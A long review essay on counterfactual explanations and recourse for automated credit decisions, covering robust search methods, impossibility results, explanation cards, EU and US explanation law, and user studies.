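ROAR recommends larger changes partly because of its search method, as Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) show in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*. They solve the problem exactly for linear models when the sizes of the weight changes add up to at most α. The worst change then puts all of α into the weight of the person's largest feature, so the program has to check only two changed models per feature. They compare methods by price, which is the worst-case loss plus the weighted distance. ROAR's price was 21% to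 100% above the minimum on German Credit and 63% to 2,500% above it on business loans, though the 2,500% is relative to a minimum of only 0.04. They claim the same result for other limits on the weights, such as Euclidean distance, but this must be wrong, because the worst change is then spread over all the weights.

### Models that are equally accurate

A limit on the size of weight changes is somewhat arbitrary, because a lender would not adopt every model within it. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, instead consider every model whose training loss is within ε of the best, known as the Rashomon set. They approximate this set with an ellipsoid around the best weights θ. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

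θ·x′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

where H describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. The square root is large for inputs unlike those in the training data. If income and savings usually rise together, for example, a model can shift weight from one to the other and remain about as accurate. All these models will agree about an applicant with plenty of both, but not about one with a high income and no savings. This helps to explain why realistic counterfactuals are more likely to remain valid under alternative models, a result that Jiang and colleagues report from earlier work.

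On credit data from FICO, every ElliCE counterfactual worked for all the networks that Turbal and colleagues retrained from other random starts, at an average distance of 3.53. For T:Rex, an earlier method, 83% of counterfactuals did, at an average distance of 3.12. When the alternatives came from adding random noise to one network's weights, 100% of ElliCE's counterfactuals worked and 1% of T:Rex's did, but ElliCE's average distance rose to 4.91. For linear models, Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger ε always requires a larger change from the applicant. ElliCE's guarantee covers the ellipsoid rather than the true Rashomon set, and in a neural network it covers only changes to the last layer.

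### Testing every method on the same changes

Researchers have usually tested each robust method on the kind of change it was built for. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested several methods on the same eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled data, mislabelled cases and different network sizes. APΔS tries small random changes to a network's weights, and RNCE guards against every weight change up to a fixed size. BetaRCE trains 32 networks on resampled data and uses them to estimate the chance that the advice will stay valid. RobX moves the candidate counterfactual towards a real case around which the network's scores are high and steady.

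The table gives the share of requests that led to valid advice, averaged over the changed models, and the average distance from the original input:

| Method | Breast cancer | FICO credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 68%, 1.16 | 52%, 0.44 |
| APΔS | 53%, 0.69 | 94%, 0.36 |
| ROAR | 95%, 1.23 | 86%, 0.48 |
| Nearest real case | 95%, 1.55 | 83%, 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97%, 1.86 | 98%, 0.92 |
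| RNCE | 99%, 1.57 | 99%, 0.95 |
| RobX, less strict setting | 100%, 1.92 | 100%, 0.96 |

RobX's advice almost never failed, but it was about twice as far from the original input as the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method. On the credit data, APΔS gave advice that was closer than that method's and much more likely to stay valid, so Wachter and colleagues' method had not found the closest counterfactuals.

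On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's valid counterfactuals stayed valid after small weight changes, the kind it was designed for, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from new starting weights. Small weight changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered about 5%. When Kostrzewa and Zięba widened the limit on weight changes enough to cover independently trained networks, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with completely different weights, so a limit wide enough to include both also includes many useless networks.

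The methods that did well have practical limits. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that RobX depends on how well the model's scores reflect real probabilities, and that BetaRCE must query its whole ensemble for every candidate. Artelt and colleagues note that for ReLU networks, finding the closest counterfactual that is valid under every permitted change is NP-hard. The benchmark also let every feature change freely, and none of its changed models used data from a later period. The business-loan results are therefore a better warning of what can happen to advice that takes years to follow, even without counting shifts caused by people following the advice.

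### Why similar people cannot always get similar advice

The sudden switch between the two neighbours' advice is not a fault of the search. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models such jumps are unavoidable. They treat an explanation as an arrow that starts at the person's input. For a counterfactual, the arrow is x′ − x. They then ask for two properties:

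- Recourse sensitivity: if the person can get a good enough result by moving at most a distance δ, the arrow points towards such a result. Its length does not matter.
- Robustness: the arrow changes continuously as the input changes.

The theorem requires that the benefit to the person depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Some change in output must satisfy her, and an unchanged output must not. She must also be allowed to move along some straight line longer than δ. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties. This remains true if people can change only a limited number of features.

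A model with one feature and a score of x² shows why. Suppose everyone wants to raise their score by at least 1 and can move at most 2. Someone at −1 can succeed only by moving left, since moving right by 2 would take her to 1, which has the same score. Someone at 1 can succeed only by moving right. Anyone between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed by moving either way. If an arrow points left at −1 and right at 1 and changes continuously in between, it must shrink to zero at some point, and it gives no direction to a person there, even though she could have succeeded by moving either way.

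The conflict does not arise if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two approved inputs is also approved. Each person then has a single closest counterfactual, which shifts smoothly as her figures change. Linear lenders meet this condition, but the three-tree forest does not. It approves people with an income of £46,000 and savings of £5,500, and people with £39,000 and £8,500, but refuses anyone halfway between them.

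Fokkema and colleagues say that recourse should take priority when the two properties conflict, and suggest offering a set of options instead of one. This works well for the neighbours because the lender can give them nearly identical advice, which is to either earn about £5,000 more or save about £1,700 more.

### What applicants take for granted

Even if the model stays the same, people may read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan depends on the first two of these assumptions, and she may also make the third:

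| Assumption | In her case | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A balance above $14,000 also works | Raising the feature by any amount from the counterfactual keeps the score at or above the threshold |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still works when she is 34 and earns more | Every input in some box around x′ reaches the threshold |
| Stability around the input | People like her get the same advice | Every input in some box around x falls short of the threshold, but reaches it after the same change x′ − x |

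Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree and a random forest of 20 trees on Californian census data to predict whether people have a high income. Around their example, the decision tree's boundary satisfied all three assumptions. The random forest's boundary was jagged and satisfied none of them, and working more hours than advised could switch the prediction back. Someone who sees only the counterfactual cannot tell which kind of model produced it.

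They also prove that a counterfactual without either kind of stability is uninformative. They call an explanation informative if it reduces how well the models consistent with it could fit random labels on random inputs. A counterfactual fixes the output at one point, but a continuous function can still take any values at any finite number of other points. Adding monotonicity in one feature constrains the function only along a line, and a randomly drawn input has zero probability of lying on it. A box has volume, so some inputs will fall inside it, and the applicant knows the decision for all of them.

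The theorem assumes that the model could be any continuous function. If the applicant knew the lender used a linear model, a single counterfactual would rule out many possibilities. An informative explanation also isn't necessarily useful, because a box of any size satisfies the theorem, even one that lets her income vary by only a penny.

### The card for a refused borrower

Günther and colleagues therefore propose that providers add an explanation card, which states how far each assumption holds. Their main example uses a decision tree trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds the following:

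- The advice remains valid if she saves more than 100 marks, as long as she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Changes to other features, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

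These limits are easy to compute for a decision tree. DiCE finds the counterfactual, and the conditions on the path to the counterfactual's leaf define a box in which the tree approves everyone. To find the people who should get the same advice, the program shifts this box back by the advised change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf.

The limits matter because few people would guess some of them. For example, one card for the census tree advises someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice still holds if she works longer hours, but the guarantee ends if she goes beyond a master's, for example by getting a doctorate.

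The warning about jobs and dependants is vaguer than it needs to be. Within a leaf, each feature either has known limits or has no effect, so the card could state exactly which changes are safe. Going outside the limits ends the guarantee, but it does not necessarily lead to a refusal, as a reader might assume. If she opened a checking account, the tree may still approve her in another leaf.

### Is it enough to state the limits?

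Günther and colleagues argue that cards shift responsibility from users to providers, who must spell out what people can conclude. This is better than expecting a borrower to guess the shape of a decision boundary. The researchers also argue that this shift could help providers comply with the EU's AI Act. They leave it to future user studies to test whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

However, a card cannot make unstable advice stable. For a complicated forest, the lender might have to state on the card that the advice holds only if the applicant's income stays within £200 of its current level. That would warn her not to rely on the advice, but she would still have no plan. The lender could then search for a counterfactual in the middle of a larger box, though she would usually have to make larger changes to reach it.

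The cards also describe only the current model, and neither example mentions retraining. The tree that requires 100 marks today may require 150 after an update, and the applicant would then be refused even if she had stayed within every limit on her card. A robust search would set a higher savings target now, which would protect her from some updates. Another approach adds earlier advice to the training data so that later models are more likely to approve people who followed it, but *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* notes that this is impossible if someone else manages the model.

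A simpler solution is for the lender to put an expiry date on the card and promise to judge her by the current model until then. She would have to save no more than the closest counterfactual requires. The lender would bear the risk that its old model had become inaccurate. That seems fair, since the lender decides when to retrain and she can't know when that will happen.

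## Legal duties to explain, and who chooses the explanation

European data protection law and American credit law can both require a lender to explain why it refused an applicant. Neither requires the lender to tell her what would get her the loan, let alone to honour that advice until a fixed date. The European duty to explain is much clearer now than it was when Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations.

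### The case for explaining voluntarily

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues saw four obstacles to getting explanations under the GDPR. First, they held that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. Second, any such right would cover only fully automated decisions. Third, complex models are hard to explain, and an account of how they work might mean little to the people affected. Fourth, companies want to protect trade secrets and other people's data, and to stop applicants from gaming their models.

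Wachter and colleagues argued that no binding right to an explanation existed because the GDPR mentions one only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding introductory text. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general overview of the system that a company could put in its privacy notice. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities supported this reading, describing the right of access as a form of general oversight rather than a right to have a particular decision explained.

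Counterfactuals could avoid these obstacles because they do not describe the model. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to provide them unconditionally, after approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part and however minor the effects. This proposal went far beyond the scope of the GDPR, but compliance was voluntary, and the main incentive it offered companies was public trust.

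### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union removed the first obstacle in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

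The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer.

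The Viennese court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Even if the model is complex, the explanation must be concise and intelligible so that she can express her view and contest the decision.

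Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges therefore agreed with Wachter and colleagues that people need something other than the model's internal workings, but rejected the view that no right to an explanation existed.

The Court rejected a blanket exemption for trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR because it settled the question in advance.

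### Is a counterfactual now enough, or required?

One paragraph of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. The Court of Justice wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This is strong support for companies that want to use counterfactuals, but "could" leaves the decision to the national court. The judgment does not oblige a company to give a counterfactual, let alone the closest one, a realistic one or one that the person could act on. A semifactual, which says that a given change would have made no difference, would also fit the paragraph's wording.

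A counterfactual on its own may also give too little information. The Court requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The first invented lender scores income, years in the current job and missed payments, but "With an income of £45,000 you would have been offered the loan" mentions only income. The lender could solve this by adding a list of the data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is not binding, but it goes slightly further than the judgment, adding that people must also be able to understand how the company used their data.

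CK's case shows how much depends on the choice of counterfactual. The expert gave her date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. A recourse program would normally treat age and sex as fixed, so it would never produce the counterfactuals most likely to help her contest the score. She also cannot run the model, so she would have to trust that a counterfactual was valid, and the company had already told her that her credit was very good. The Court did say that the company must explain any difference between the result of the real profiling and the result it reported to her.

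In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions so that a company could rely on a contract to justify a fully automated decision even if a person could have made it. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider package of changes in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The text that the Court interpreted therefore remained in force.

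### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right does not help an applicant if a loan officer considers her score but genuinely makes the decision himself. The EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. Article 86 of the Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*) lets a person demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and, as the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, creditworthiness assessment.

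The organisation must explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. "Main elements" sounds more like a list of reasons than a counterfactual, though a counterfactual could be part of the answer. Günther and colleagues point out that this duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its developer, so a bank that buys its scoring model will need suitable material from the supplier. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. BEUC, a consumer federation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice gave the GDPR right the same purpose.

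Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed much of the Act a few days earlier but did not amend Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

The right may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed part includes the rules for classifying credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a lender can argue that Article 86 does not cover its system because the system is not high-risk. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, so a private lender could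 avoid the duty for years by keeping its old model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

### Does a list of reasons amount to a counterfactual?

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to say how a factor counted against her, so the lender can give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

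The commentary also suggests ways for a lender with a scoring system to identify the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Another is to compare her with applicants who only just passed. Our applicant to the first invented lender scored 70 and needed 100. Suppose that all applicants average £40,000 of income, five years in the job and 0.5 missed payments, and that those who just passed average £32,000, nine years and 0.9 missed payments. Her points compare as follows:

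| Factor | Her points | All applicants | Gap | Just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | −20 | 64 | −4 |
| Years in job | 30 | 25 | +5 | 45 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −5 | −15 | −9 | −11 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | −30 | 100 | −30 |

The first method ranks income as the main reason and counts her time in the job in her favour. The second ranks her time in the job as the main reason and income last. Both lists are accurate, and the lender may choose either method.

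Both lists resemble feature-importance scores with the amounts removed, and neither is a counterfactual. Raising her income to the overall average would bring her to only 90 points, and nine years in the job would bring her to only 85. She cannot learn from the lists that either change would still lead to a refusal, or that an income of £45,000 would be enough.

The counterfactual cannot replace the list either, because "With an income of £45,000" leaves out her missed payments. These are a substantial factor by both methods, and the commentary does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason. An American lender that wants to give counterfactuals must therefore add them to the notice.

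### Who decides what the applicant hears

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticise both kinds of explanation together because each highlights a few features and leaves out the rest. They argue that both rely on easily overlooked assumptions. Some of these have already caused problems for the invented lenders, such as the assumptions that a changed feature corresponds to something a person can do, that changes in different features can be compared using the data alone, and that the model stays the same. Another is that a feature matters only for the decision at hand. An applicant who takes on night shifts to raise her income may get the loan but see much less of her children, and no distance computed from the lender's records accounts for that.

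Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions mathematically, with causal models, personal constraints and searches that allow for retraining. But a program can account for an applicant's inability to work evenings only if she tells the lender about her family. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here. Explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet to make them useful, the lender must either pry into an applicant's life or decide for her what she would find acceptable. They also object that the lender gains unchecked power because it chooses which features to mention.

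Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, show what a lender could do with that power. A bank's model refuses a 65-year-old, and two counterfactuals are true:

- If she had been five to ten years younger, she would have received the loan.
- If she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year, she would have received the loan.

In their example, age weighed most in the decision, and the counterfactual about age was also the closest. A program designed for recourse would discard that counterfactual and tell the applicant about her debt instead. The advice might help her, but it would hide the main reason for the refusal. In the United States, it could also hide a breach of the law, since Regulation B bars scoring systems from counting age against applicants aged 62 or over.

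Choosing which counterfactual to give has been compared to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses of the same data and publish the one that gives a significant result. A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so someone has to filter them, and it is tempting to choose the filter after seeing the results. A company could search for explanations that conceal bias, or give different ones to the customer and the regulator.

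The comparison with p-hacking is a good one because in both cases the audience does not see what was left out. But p-hacking produces many false findings, which other researchers can expose by repeating the study. A hacked counterfactual is true of the model, so running the model on the changed input will only confirm it. To discover the problem, someone has to search for the counterfactuals that the company did not mention.

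### When advice shifts the blame

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse can shift responsibility onto the person who asked for an explanation. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke safety rules by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants could act on this explanation in their next flat, but it would be absurd. Similarly, advice to pay off debt implies that the applicant is the one who needs to change, even if the model is unfair.

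Advice can also include value judgements. A program that tells people to cut non-essential spending has to classify donations to a church or the cost of family gatherings, which some people consider essential.

They conclude that an explanation should first help people understand the decision and give the core reasons for it, whether or not anyone can act on them. It may even use an impossible change if the model allows for one. They would still allow advice on recourse, but when that advice differs from the core reason, the company should give both and call the advice a recommendation.

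This is a good answer to the objection that people want advice they can use. Another objection is that every true counterfactual gives some understanding of the model. They reply that a remote counterfactual gives only a trivial amount, as in the fountains example. They also consider the objection that no counterfactual can be "the" reason when many are true, and reply that true reasons can still differ in importance.

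That last reply is less convincing, because a factor's importance depends on whom the applicant is compared with. For our applicant, the most important factor is her income when the lender compares her with all applicants, but her time in the job when it compares her with those who narrowly passed. In the example of the 65-year-old, the most heavily weighted feature is also the one that changes in the closest counterfactual, but the two often differ. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest looking for features that matter across many people's counterfactuals, but admit that they have not solved the problem. They also accept that other methods may be better than counterfactuals at finding core reasons. A lender told to report the core reason would therefore still have some choice over which reason to give.

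Their most practical proposal, which does not depend on solving this, is that researchers "pre-register" the assumptions behind a method, as scientists register a planned analysis before they see the data, and then keep to them. For a lender, this would mean publishing its distance measure, its scales and the features it treats as fixed before any applicant asks for an explanation. The lender could then no longer pick a convenient counterfactual for each case. It could still register a convenient rule, such as one that never changes age, but an auditor could see the rule and object to it.

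They also want companies to stop offering tools that let people browse counterfactuals until they find one they like. This seems right for a manager looking for a way to justify a refusal, but it is harder to defend for the applicant. Giving her several counterfactuals widens her choice, but the lender still picks them. A tool that let her try out changes to her own file would take that power away from the lender. The 65-year-old could enter a younger age and see the decision change. But she might stop at the first answer that suited her, so the tool would work best alongside an explanation produced by a registered method.

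### Explanations that reveal too much, or mislead by design

Such a tool would worry the lender, and Barocas and colleagues recognise a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. One counterfactual reveals very little, as Wachter and colleagues argued, but each one shows something about the decision boundary, and a large enough collection could help a competitor imitate the model. Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data, most obviously when a method returns a real customer's record as the counterfactual. A lender can limit how many explanations it gives and avoid methods that return real records, though such limits also reduce what an honest applicant can learn.

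A company can also build a model whose explanations make its decisions look better than they are. Experiments by Slack and colleagues on recourse for different groups showed that the standard search for counterfactuals may then give reassuring results that a different search would contradict. Neither pre-registration nor a check that each counterfactual is valid would reveal this, because the company would be following its published method and every explanation would be true.

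Detecting it requires someone who has access to the model and no stake in the result, and who can run other searches that let features such as age and sex change. The GDPR already allows data protection authorities to demand all the information they need for their tasks. In a case like CK's, an authority could use that power to compare the counterfactual she received with others she was not given.

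## Whether counterfactuals help people understand and decide

A counterfactual explanation can describe the model accurately and satisfy a court without helping the person who receives it. Advocates often favor counterfactuals because people already reason with them in everyday life. That makes them familiar, but only experiments can show whether they help people understand a model or make better decisions.

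### What people imagine without help

After something bad happens, people often imagine how it could have gone better. A student with a poor mark might think "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" and resolve to study more. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, describe such thoughts as a roadmap for future plans. Designers of recourse want counterfactuals to serve the same purpose.

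In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the psychologist Ruth Byrne (2019) surveyed this research for people who build AI systems. As Freiesleben summarises her findings, when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to change events that were recent, exceptional and within someone's control, and they add things more readily than they take things away. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) note in *Features of Explainability* that people who imagine how an accident could have been avoided rarely change continuous quantities such as time or speed.

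An algorithm that minimises distance does not account for most of this. It cannot use how recent or exceptional an event was unless the file records it, and it does not favour additions. Suppose the applicant refused by the first invented lender had a perfect record until she missed two payments this spring. She will probably think "if only I hadn't missed those payments", although a clean record alone would not have got her the loan. The algorithm's answer, that a higher income would have got her the loan, would come to mind less easily, but it is true of the model. A mismatch between the two is not always a fault, because the algorithm's answer can correct a mistaken belief.

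People's own counterfactuals can also involve larger changes than an algorithm's. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* notes that few researchers have asked people to supply their own. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who did so for images made broad changes that led to typical examples, rather than minimal changes.

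Psychology does not clearly predict that counterfactuals will work better than other explanations. Celar and Byrne explain that "because I had extra time, I got high marks" initially brings one possibility to mind, while "if I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" brings two, the imagined success and the actual failure. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both possibilities. Thinking about the second possibility gives people more information but takes more effort.

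### How many methods anyone has tested

Most researchers who propose a method never test it on people. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 21% included any user test and about 7% tested the specific properties claimed for the method. Some later papers, including one by Röber and colleagues, give 7% as the share with any user test, apparently because they confused the two figures. The number of methods has grown to over 350, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025).

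Researchers need to test whether people benefit from properties of counterfactuals such as proximity and plausibility. Not every algorithm needs its own experiment, since two algorithms that return the same counterfactual will help people equally.

An explanation can benefit people by satisfying them, by helping them predict what the model will do, or by helping them make better decisions of their own. Questionnaires measure only satisfaction. For example, *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) proposes seven questions about whether people can act on an explanation. The answers distinguish between types of explanation and agree with human judgements, but they don't show whether a plan based on the explanation would work.

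### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to test an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether they had eaten. Participants guessed the app's answer for 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that three units instead of four would have kept John under the limit. Another saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only "John is over the limit". Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

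| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, which received no explanations, but the gain was fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The counterfactual group was not significantly more accurate than the causal group, though it was much more satisfied and trusting. Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the counterfactual and control groups.

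The type of feature made more difference. With practice, people improved on questions about a person's sex and whether they had eaten, but not on those about weight, units of alcohol or drinking time, whichever explanation they saw. Most search methods put changes of category and changes of amount on a common scale and then treat them alike, so they don't favour the features that people find easier to learn.

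Celar and Byrne repeated the comparison with 177 people and asked them to rate each explanation as they read it. Half used the alcohol app. The others used a chemical safety app with the same numbers under unfamiliar labels, so that "units of alcohol" became "pH". People again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

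People may be satisfied with explanations they haven't learned from because they overestimate how well they understand things. *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2023) describes experiments in which people thought they knew how a device worked until they had to explain it. But satisfaction does not always exceed understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict a model's outputs without reliably increasing their confidence or trust. A company therefore can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its customers have understood an explanation.

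### When people decide for themselves

In their next experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that each new case described them and to say whether they would be willing to drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had seen counterfactuals made more correct decisions than those who had seen causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are especially useful for personal decisions because people normally use them to plan their own behaviour.

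The details make the overall benefit of counterfactuals less convincing. They led to better decisions than causal explanations when it was safe to go ahead, by about 15 percentage points judging from the reported confidence interval, but to worse decisions when it was unsafe, by about 8 points. Celar and Byrne interpret this to mean that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, as when a driver under the limit learns that an empty stomach would have put him over it. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals had simply made people more willing to drive. There was still a small net benefit because the gain was larger than the loss, but it is doubtful that a safety app would be better for making people bolder.

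A refused borrower receives a counterfactual about a good outcome that did not happen, the kind that did worse in this experiment. Her task is also different, because she wants to change the decision rather than judge new cases.

In two further experiments with 370 people, Celar and Byrne tested apps that were always wrong. Counterfactuals had no advantage over causal explanations with these apps, in ratings or in results. With the alcohol app, people relied on what they already knew and agreed with its decisions only 42% to 43% of the time. With the chemical app, they had no such knowledge and agreed about half the time.

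### Following advice too closely

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos designed a task much closer to recourse. Their 100 participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. A model had scored each student on four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course raised one skill by one star. The students were short of money for rent, so participants had to get them accepted as quickly as possible.

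For some students, participants saw the closest accepted CV as a counterfactual. For others, they saw the three most important skills, ranked, much like the reasons that American lenders give. The model did not take the timetable into account, and the timetable sometimes clashed with this advice. When it did, following the counterfactual took three semesters, while a different choice of courses would have taken two.

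| Result | Counterfactual | List of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable suits the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable clashes | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted, and it delayed students when the timetable clashed. Most participants followed the counterfactual exactly. With the list of skills, more of them looked for a compromise, such as choosing the second most important skill because its course came earlier. Yet 74% said they preferred the counterfactual, often because it gave exact numbers.

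In a later experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those who saw the list, but were still slower when the timetable clashed. This supports giving people several options, though two options may both be unsuitable. None of the experiments gave participants a counterfactual and a list together, a combination that could show people what change is enough and where they might look for an alternative.

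The researchers built the clash into the task, so the results show that counterfactuals can lead to worse plans, but not how often this happens. Clashes are probably common in real life, because no lender's records include everything that affects an applicant's choices.

### The closest case, a realistic case or a range

Researchers who design search methods to favour realistic counterfactuals assume that people will learn more from them. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with a game called Alien Zoo. Players feed a group of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the group grows or shrinks depending on the diet. After every two rounds, players see which choices would have led to a better result. In an earlier study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), Kuhl and colleagues used the game to compare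 this feedback with no explanation and reported that the counterfactuals helped.

In the new study, 40 players saw the closest counterfactual and 34 saw the closest one that also occurred in the training data. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had more aliens by the last two of the twelve rounds, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the realistic ones to work better. The difference over the whole game was not significant. The closest counterfactuals probably helped more in the late rounds because a smaller change makes it easier to see which plant mattered.

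The groups gave similar answers about how useful and understandable the feedback was, and they did not differ significantly in identifying which plants mattered. The players who saw the closest counterfactuals did no better than chance at naming the relevant plants, even though they fed the aliens better. This suggests that people can learn to act well without being able to say what they have learned.

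Players could not recognise a realistic diet because nobody knows what aliens eat, whereas a homeowner would immediately see that five bedrooms in 75 square metres is odd. The result therefore applies best to people who are new to a subject, and it does not show that unrealistic advice would help a borrower.

Counterfactual explanations can also give a range instead of a single point. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 people explanations of refused loan applications. Some saw a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. Others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, within which the model would approve every application. Participants answered twelve questions about which changes would work, whether the model would approve a new application, and which small change would be most likely to reverse an approval.

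| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

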